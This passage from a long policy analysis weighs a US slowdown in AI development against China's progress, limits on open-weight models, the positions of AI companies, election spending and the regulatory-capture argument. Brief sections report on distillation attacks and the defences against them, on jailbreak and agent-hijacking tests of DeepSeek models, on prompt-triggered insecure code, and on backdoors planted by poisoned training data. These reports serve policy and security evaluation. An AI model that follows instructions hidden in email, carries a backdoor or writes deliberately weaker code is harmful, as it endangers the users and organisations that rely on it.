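If *d* is 50% and the lead is seven months, American developers could work at half speed for two years and still be a month ahead. A third year at that speed would put them two months behind.

### Longer testing before release

In ChinaTalk's second case, developers keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk thinks American regulation is heading this way. The delay would leave Chinese companies with older models to copy.

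Suppose every American release comes six months later than it would have done. At the start, the best public American model is seven months ahead of China's, and the best unreleased one is nine months ahead. China loses *d* × 6 months of progress, which gives these results once the delay has taken full effect:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the US (*d*) | Lead of the best unreleased American model | Lead of the best public American model |
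|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 months | 1 month |
| 50% | 12 months | 4 months |
| 100% | 15 months | 7 months |

In this example, the American lead in unreleased models never shrinks, and it grows if China depends on American models at all. This is the lead that matters for military power, provided the government can use unreleased models. The lead in public models matters more for sales, and it shrinks unless China depends on American models completely. A delay would therefore worry companies more than defence officials.

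The example assumes that American developers can keep training at full speed with less revenue. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose some, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. Theft is a bigger problem for the argument. If Chinese spies stole a finished model during the extra six months, they would have it before the public did. A law that lengthened testing would also need to protect the model's weights.

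### Chinese methods and new defences against copying

Some people think losing access to American models would barely affect Chinese developers, which would make *d* small. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation gives a model a good start in learning to reason but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Chinese developers have made important advances of their own, especially in efficiency, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention.

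*Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that such advances can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Developers need compute to test ideas, so those with more of it can test more, and American companies can copy published Chinese methods as easily as Chinese companies can copy American ones. It also says that Chinese developers can't get everything by distillation, because they still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

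The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* infers heavy copying from the fact that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. This is weak evidence, because one would also expect a steady lag if the ratio of American to Chinese compute had stayed about the same. Epoch's essay favours that explanation.

ByteDance may provide a better test. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that it would stop distilling other companies' models, because copying would let it keep closing the gap but make it hard to get ahead. The Hindustan Times article reported that he acknowledged the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind, which suggests that distillation matters a good deal. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes another reported motive, to avoid angering the White House. If ByteDance catches up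 with its Chinese rivals without distillation, the case for a high *d* will be weaker.

American developers are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated systems to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of people trying to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

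Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through overseas proxies. It also describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning also does less to protect its programming skill, because customers can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Programming is the skill Chinese companies seem to have copied most, and the one most useful for automating AI research.

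If the defences against distillation work, the American lead should grow, but *d*, the drag that an American slowdown puts on Chinese developers, will fall because they will have less to lose from it. On IFP's numbers, and assuming that distillation recovers half of any lead, these two effects cancel out. A 6.5-month lead with distillation shrinks by half a month for each month of progress given up, and a 13-month lead without distillation shrinks by a full month, so in both cases American developers could give up 13 months of progress before China drew level. Better defences would therefore give the United States a larger lead at any moment, but they might not let it slow down for longer. Adding the months gained by blocking distillation to the drag on China from having less to distil would count the same months twice.

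### AI that does AI research

The formula assumes steady progress, but progress may not be steady once AI does much of the research. *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls AI-assisted research a "wildcard" that could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

If automated research doubled the speed of American progress while China's stayed the same, a seven-month lead would grow to 19 months in a year. Under a rule that prevented the speed-up, the United States would lose those 12 extra months but keep its original seven. If China automated its own research and doubled its speed while the rule kept American developers at their current speed, China would catch up in seven months. The danger in a limit on automated research therefore depends heavily on whether Chinese developers can automate their research too.

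Companies that rely on distillation may struggle to build self-improving AI. Researchers at Chinese laboratories said in a Hindustan Times article that it might need sophisticated infrastructure these companies wouldn't have. Theft could change this quickly. IFP warns that a country that stole a model capable of automating research could use it to train its own.

It is also unclear how much a slowdown would reduce the pace of AI progress. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent Mythos models are improving on a faster trend, but Epoch's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP's version of pacing would apply only to automated research that crossed a danger threshold, and progress under it might still be much faster than it is today.

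### Talent, electricity and data

Qian finds that several of China's advantages matter little for a slowdown, though some people think they will soon help it catch up despite the US lead in models.

The first is talent. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Qian puts pay at leading Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of the American level. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025, although several well-known researchers have returned to China. That count covers only people who had already moved to the United States. 80,000 Hours reports that more of China's top researchers now stay in China, so the United States could keep nearly all the researchers it has and still attract fewer new ones.

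Besides the shortage of chips, Qian notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, so the national total is a poor guide to how much is available for AI. IFP is more worried about electricity, because China added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, while a new American transmission line takes about ten years to plan, permit and build. Both can be right, because chips are the tighter limit over the next few years and electricity could matter more if China solves its chip problem.

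Qian also disputes the assumption that China's surveillance system and large population give it more data. Developers in both countries do their initial training on much the same internet data, Qian argues, and only about 1.1% of that content is in Chinese. Chinese apps such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their data, and Chinese companies have little reason to share it with one another. Later stages of training now matter more. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that these stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. They need specialised data and tasks rather than raw records of what people do, and China's industry for producing such data is still young.

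Qian thinks that fear of China, rather than any benchmark, makes the current lead seem too small. This would explain why nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic and IFP have estimated how large a lead policy could achieve, but their estimates don't show when lawmakers could start to slow down. Anthropic says that closing gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and IFP thinks more than two years is possible in the best case.

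Anyone who proposes a slowdown could calculate the lead it requires. For example, if American developers worked at half speed for two years, they would need to start with a nine-month lead to finish three months ahead if *d* is 50%, or a 15-month lead if *d* is zero. ChinaTalk estimates that the United States already leads by about nine months.

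## Whether limits on open models would favour Chinese ones

The United States leads China in capability, but by most counts people now use Chinese open-weight models more than American ones. Opponents of limits on open release say the limits would widen that gap, because anyone who wanted an American open model would take a Chinese one instead. This substitution argument has four premises:

1. Developers want open models, and American limits would not reduce that demand.
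2. The limits would stop American firms from releasing models they would otherwise have released.
3. Chinese firms would supply models about as good.
4. Users would then depend on systems shaped by Beijing, and nobody would be any safer.

Hedlin, who wants the United States to develop safer open models, argues that closed American models can't win these users over, because open ones often cost less and let a company keep its data on its own systems. The July letter posted by Microsoft (2026) similarly argues that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem, not on one frontier model.

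The argument works best against limits on models no better than the ones Chinese developers already publish. Suppose an American developer keeps such a model closed, and 80 of every 100 people who would have misused it download an equally capable Chinese model instead. The limit has then prevented at most a fifth of the misuse. But if the American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, the limit also denies those 80 people a model that strong for about six months.

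### What the usage figures measure

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Hugging Face (2026) gives a lower Chinese share for its site as a whole. The Manhattan Institute adds figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

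| Measure | Chinese share | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of tracked language models, year to March 2026 | 62% | Calculated from Lambert and Brand's totals |
| Downloads across Hugging Face, year to February 2026 | 41%, against 36.5% for American models | Hugging Face; American share from the Manhattan Institute |
| New models adapted from tracked ones, February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
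| Text processed by the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73% | OpenRouter data in Lambert and Brand |
| All text processed through OpenRouter, April 2026 | Over 45% | Manhattan Institute |

A download here is any request for a model's files, so the count doesn't measure how much a model is used. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds a download each time, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it for a million customers adds only one. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash handled 27% of the open-model text on OpenRouter a month after its release but did not have a matching number of downloads.

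OpenRouter measures use more directly, but it misses customers who buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic, so 45% is not China's share of the world's AI use. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* cites a similar service, Vercel's, where open models from all countries, not just China, handled 54% of the text on 25 August, down from 62% three days earlier.

Counts of adapted models also vary. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with Qwen's name. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research (2026), found 151,448 derived models.

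Most of these downloads have little to do with frontier rules. About three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the models the American laws cover. China could therefore keep its lead in downloads whatever Congress did about frontier models.

### Kimi K3 and the reasons for adoption

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is much closer to the frontier. According to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, it rivalled the best American models in several areas, though not in cyber, and its release shook investors' confidence in the American lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

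K3 has at least 2 trillion parameters, so it needs about a terabyte of memory even if each parameter takes up only half a byte. Most firms would have to rent it from a hosting company. Its fame is also poor evidence of wide use. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (early 2026) found that few developers had adopted models from Moonshot and other newer Chinese companies, compared with the number who had adopted Qwen.

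Price is the main attraction of Chinese open models. Any company with servers can offer them to customers, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Licences are another attraction, since 81% of Chinese open models above 20 billion parameters have one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Chinese developers also release new models more regularly, which helps because interest in an open model lasts only about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face.

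Models from other countries can have these advantages too. By May 2026, developers had downloaded the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss 37.8 million times, about six times as often as the next most popular model in its size class. There is demand for open models, and American firms can meet it when they choose to.

### What keeps American models closed

The second premise is the weakest. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in December 2024, and no American frontier law was in force until January 2026. Developers may have worried about future laws, but they had strong commercial reasons to keep their models closed. A company can charge more for a model that nobody else can host. The Manhattan Institute says the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Hedlin notes that some open-weight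 developers struggle to raise money because they give their weights away.

The state laws' compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations also leaves American firms plenty of room to compete with Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An American developer could use four times as much compute and publish the model without reaching the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so its strictest duties could apply to that model.

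A test before release would stop only the models that failed it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in its most dangerous form and then published it. The substitution argument is stronger if an American model fails a test and a Chinese developer may publish an equally dangerous one without testing it.

The White House's voluntary testing programme doesn't favour Chinese open models over American ones, because it exempts both. The Straits Times reported in August that Chinese open models were exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that American ones were exempt too, though officials might include open models later if their capabilities jumped.

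### Security flaws and political bias

The Manhattan Institute collects several tests that support part of the fourth premise. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tried common jailbreaks on DeepSeek's models. The most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek were also 12 times more likely, on average, to be hijacked.

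The hijacking result matters more for an honest user. Someone with bad intentions can strip the safeguards from any open model, but a company whose agent reads email needs a model that won't follow instructions hidden in a message. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights doesn't cause the weakness.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. They did so in English, and even when the testers had downloaded the weights.

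Two private companies found that political details in a prompt could make Chinese models write less secure code. CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet, even if the subject was irrelevant to the task. Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

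Booz Allen sells security services to that government, so it has an interest in the result. CrowdStrike's result is harder to dismiss, because the company signed the July letter supporting open weights. Neither result shows that anyone planted the flaws, which might be a side effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects. The Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state, but that users can't rule one out, since as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can create one.

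### Whether Beijing controls downloaded models

Biased or insecure output is a kind of influence rather than control, since the Chinese government can't switch off a copy of Qwen on a server in Brazil or read what its users type. A business that relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access to it in June because of a US government order, while one running its own copy of a Chinese model would have kept its access. A customer who uses a Chinese company's own servers is more exposed, because the company can see the data and end the service.

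Dependence on Chinese developers grows over time because users will want the next version. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) adds that Qwen's users might buy more from Chinese cloud companies and think better of China. These are gains for Beijing, but much smaller ones than the power to turn off other countries' AI.

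### China's proposed export controls

The Chinese government may also decide to limit what its own developers publish, which would weaken the third premise. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but also for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because China already monitors its internet closely, but he thinks a serious cyber threat could. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern among Chinese experts about misuse of open models.

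On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk, a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on some measure. Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models already meet the parameter threshold. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

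The effect of China's proposed AI export controls on open models depends on how officials use the licences. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* that the government would offer streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for open-source AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether this would be just extra paperwork or a new means of control. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it could stop the supply. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps and online services.

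The draft would ban some exports outright, including AI that is highly successful at running malicious code, escaping from test environments and copying itself. American tests would cover much the same abilities. If China enforced such a ban, an American limit on the most dangerous open models would not lead their users to switch to Chinese ones, because Chinese developers couldn't publish equivalents either. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the final rules could be looser.

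### Policies for each answer

Someone who thinks Chinese models are the danger might restrict those models. In July, American officials considered sanctioning Chinese developers of open models, putting them on a trade blacklist and banning US cloud companies from doing business with them, but backed off after the industry protested, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. More than 200 start-ups had written to oppose an outright ban, The Indian Express reported. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had blacklisted none of these developers over distillation.

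Officials could also discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes procurement rules, security warnings and liability for American hosts. Such measures might keep insecure code out of American hospitals and banks, but they would not reduce adoption in other countries, and attackers would ignore them.

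Export controls could instead slow Chinese developers before they publish a model. Khawam's point about chokepoints applies here too. The accusations against Moonshot suggest two chokepoints, the chips used to train a model and the closed models a developer might copy. If Kratsios is right, limits on both had already failed in K3's case.

If commercial motives keep American models closed, the remedy is to change the incentives. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American laboratories antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open releases. This relies on the laboratories wanting that protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Each released model would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so good that it threatened the developer's own business. The institute admits that the range of such models is narrow. A laboratory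 that earned billions from closed models might also decide that antitrust protection wasn't worth the open releases.

Hedlin proposes financial incentives instead. Besides payments to developers of safe open models, he wants some federal agencies to prefer American open models when they buy AI. He also suggests that closed laboratories earn some income from open release by selling American open developers the right to distil their models.

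The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is more modest. Rep. Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 10152 on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it five days later. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to find out what prevents people from using American open models, support their adoption, and publish comparisons with models from "foreign adversaries". The comparisons would cover adoption, cost and performance, with separate assessments of security and censorship.

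The sponsor's summary mentions neither a ban on Chinese models nor payments to American developers, so the bill might not lead American developers to release many more open models. But the department could use its inquiry into barriers to test the second premise, by asking American developers whether they keep their weights private because of safety rules or because they would lose sales.

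## Where the developers stand and whether rules protect incumbents

A developer that keeps its weights private to protect sales can claim it does so for safety, and a Commerce Department official would struggle to tell the difference. Most of what the industry says about regulation raises the same doubt about motives. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell closed models, ask for rules, while Nvidia, which sells chips, defends open models. Each side accuses the other of putting profit first.

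### Nine companies compared

Andreessen Horowitz is the only company in the table that doesn't build models. It invests in companies that do, including OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models.

| Company | California's bills | EU code of practice | Federal law and preemption | Open-weights letter, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 (Aug 2024); lobbied against SB 53 (2025), then asked California to strengthen it (Aug 2026) | Signed (2025) | Wants mandatory national rules, with states free to act until then (Sept 2026) | Signed after launch |
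| Anthropic | Thought SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs (Aug 2024); endorsed SB 53 (Sept 2025) | Signed (2025) | Opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws (June 2025); wants a law with tests, audits and pacing (Nov 2026) | Did not sign |
| Google | Objected to SB 1047 (2024) | Signed (2025) | Asked for preemption of state frontier rules (Mar 2025); signed the voluntary accord (Sept 2026) | Signed after launch |
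| Meta | Objected to SB 1047 (2024) | Refused (July 2025) | Funded campaigns against state AI rules (from 2025); signed the accord | Signed at launch |
| Microsoft | — | Signed (2025) | — | Led it with Nvidia |
| xAI | Elon Musk backed SB 1047 (Aug 2024) | Signed the safety chapter only (July 2025) | Signed the accord | Musk supported it, but his company did not sign |
| Nvidia | — | Not among the first signatories (Aug 2025) | Jensen Huang opposed state-by-state rules (Dec 2025); signed the accord | Led it with Microsoft |
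| Mistral | — | Signed (2025) | — | Signed at launch |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Not a developer | Its founders fund a campaign for one light national rulebook that overrides state laws | Signed at launch |

A dash doesn't mean that a company was neutral, since trade groups such as TechNet do much of the industry's lobbying.

The column on the EU code is the best guide to what companies will accept once a law exists. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went further than the Act and created legal uncertainty. Mistral, which also publishes its models' weights, did sign, so evidently not all open-weight developers find the code unworkable.

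### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta changed position

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In a letter to Senator Wiener dated 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 because it thought federal agencies should handle risks such as chemical and biological weapons. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, although the letter did mention the bill's safety protocols and its enforcement by the attorney general, but only to argue that a state shouldn't be in charge of them.

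A year later, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked Governor Newsom to align the state's rules with the EU code, which the company had just said it would sign. In a public post about that request, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state-by-state rules had held up transistor development. By June 2026 the company had come to accept the state laws as a model, and *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed a federal framework based on what those laws had in common.

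On 21 August 2026, two years to the day after its letter to Wiener, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for break-ins during training and testing and to meet stronger security requirements. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He also endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on AI auditors, and said that OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities.

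Lehane includes SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against it in 2025. Both statements can be true if OpenAI began supporting the bill after it passed.

OpenAI already said in 2024 that it wanted federal regulation. But the three federal bills it named that year would have supported a government AI safety institute, research resources and education, and none would have imposed a duty on frontier developers. OpenAI now asks for duties that would bind it, and it no longer wants the states to wait for Congress.

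OpenAI still prefers lighter duties than Anthropic does. In July 2026 the two companies endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue for penalties. OpenAI's version had none of these provisions. By September, OpenAI's Lehane was also supporting independent audits in Massachusetts.

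Anthropic has been more consistent about laws than about its own conduct. It asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024, got several, and then gave the bill cautious approval. It has since backed other state laws and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. In June 2026 Amodei set out his wider views in the essay "Policy on the AI Exponential". Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models the following day.

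In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

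A company can consistently ask for binding rules while dropping a voluntary one, because a company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals who don't, while a law restricts the rivals too. The episode weakens the case for relying on voluntary commitments, since the company that talks most about safety gave one up under competitive pressure. SB 53 wouldn't have stopped the company, because the law lets developers change their safety plans as long as they publish the new version and their reasons.

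Meta has moved towards closed models. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay that open source was the way forward for AI, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. In April 2026 the company followed its open Llama models with Muse Spark, whose weights it kept private. It still signed the July letter defending open weights, and in August it released an open model, Muse Glimmer. A company can consistently want the freedom to publish weights and not always use it. But Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private is more evidence that companies do this without any law requiring it.

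### Who signed the July letter

The letter's first signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator (AI News, 2026). According to *Cui Bono*, an essay on who gains from open weights, the list grew from 25 companies to more than 270 within two weeks.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the first weekend. Amazon also signed, according to MLex's *US technology companies defend open-source AI models* (2026). Google and Amazon have both invested heavily in Anthropic, which refused to sign. Elon Musk gave the letter his "full support", but SpaceX, which owns his AI business, did not sign, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

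OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of what it would do if officials proposed a specific restriction. That same month, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers in Washington about the risks of powerful open models. In the September post, Lehane supports both open and closed models and says safety rules shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name", but doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails a safety test.

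Four days after the letter, employees of frontier companies published a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow the technology down. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic joined as a company. Many of the employees who signed own shares in their employers, so a slowdown could cost them money, though it could also protect the companies already in front.

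### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with the candidates it helps. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The figures below come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

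| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic has given millions to a linked non-profit |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Race for New York's 12th District | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |
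| Candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic gave the money on the condition that the non-profit not spend it on elections. The gift may still have helped campaigns indirectly, by paying for other work and freeing Public First's other donors to fund them.

The totals are uncertain. The two networks' figures add up to $117 million, while a tracker run by the writer Molly White, cited by Stan, shows $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate races. The tracker leaves out state races, but Leading the Future spent just over $2 million on the only one NDTV Profit mentions, the race for governor of Florida.

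The win counts are very weak evidence of what the money did. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats where its candidates would probably have won anyway. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one such race, Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her bid for a Senate seat in South Carolina.

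The networks fought hardest over Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in the Democratic primary in June. By Sledge's count, they spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher even though Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally. Brockman had helped pay for the campaign against Bores, although OpenAI now says it supported the RAISE Act.

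The win also cost Leading the Future money. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Donors also can't rely on the candidates they help. After Leading the Future spent over $2 million on his campaign, Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First has two allies with public records on the issue, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led the work on California's and Colorado's AI laws and both won seats in the House. One of Public First's groups gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

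The spending might have had its largest effect on people these counts leave out, such as a state legislator who saw what happened to Bores and decided not to write a bill. Nobody has measured how much lawmakers fear the spending or the voters, but Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress are now more afraid of voters. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

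Leading the Future also has the easier task, because blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes, and President Trump could still veto the bill.

The donors' other political gifts were larger but concerned many issues besides AI. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put Andreessen and Horowitz's total at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife's at $50 million.

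### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. In 2023 Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" behind American bans on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believed alcohol was harmful, while the bootleggers wanted to sell it without legal competition. He thought some AI executives were like the bootleggers.

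The argument has four premises:

1. Complying with a rule has fixed costs, which are about the same for a small developer as for a large one.
2. Large closed developers can bear those costs more easily than small or open ones.
3. The large developers help to write the rules.
4. The rules then keep out rivals.

According to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily obey. He thinks these rules would eliminate start-ups and open models as competitors.

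Start-ups made a related complaint in a letter that the Little Tech Association sent to the White House for 179 companies on 22 July 2026. The bigger companies published theirs two days later. The start-ups said cutting off foreign open models would entrench incumbents and act as a tax on intelligence, according to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026). They wanted American developers to stay free to publish weights unless the government could show that publication itself created a material risk and that narrower safeguards wouldn't be enough. In *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, Constantin (2026) reported that they also warned a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

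A ban on Chinese models would probably have protected the closed developers by removing their cheapest competitors. But the start-ups were objecting to a ban, which Amodei also opposed, so their letter doesn't show that requiring developers to publish a safety plan would also protect the closed developers.

Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accepts that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable, because cheaper models are catching up while the two companies prepare to sell shares to the public. He warns against letting them form a "safety cartel", according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware. He proposes public regulation, pointing to the EU's AI Act, and wants competition law to stop companies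 locking customers in.

Von Thun's version of the capture argument is therefore strongest against voluntary schemes. If a few leading developers agree on safety standards among themselves, as Lehane proposes they do while waiting for Congress, no legislature votes on the terms and smaller rivals may have no say in them. But Lehane says such standards should complement a law, not replace it.

Amodei addressed the charge in August, in a post that Kahn describes as a response to Gavin Baker, an investor who had criticised Anthropic on a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies that have low revenue or spend little on training, or apply only to the most capable models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic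 power, but attributed this to the amount of computing it needs. Sacks replied that any AI regulator would be like a Department of Motor Vehicles, with long queues of models waiting for approval.

### Who is exempt and who lobbied

Amodei is right about most small companies. The state frontier laws put no duties on a start-up that adapts someone else's model, and only light ones on a developer below the laws' revenue threshold. Because the rules mostly burden the largest companies, they seem unlikely to protect those companies from smaller competitors.

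The first two premises are more convincing for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. In the earlier budget example, complying with three state laws cost such a company $10 million a year, or 2% of its revenue. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has reached $65 billion. If Anthropic spent three times as much on compliance, the cost would be under 0.05% of its revenue, so the smaller company's share would be more than 40 times as large. This is a real disadvantage for the smaller company, but 2% is unlikely to drive it out if it is growing as fast as successful AI developers do.

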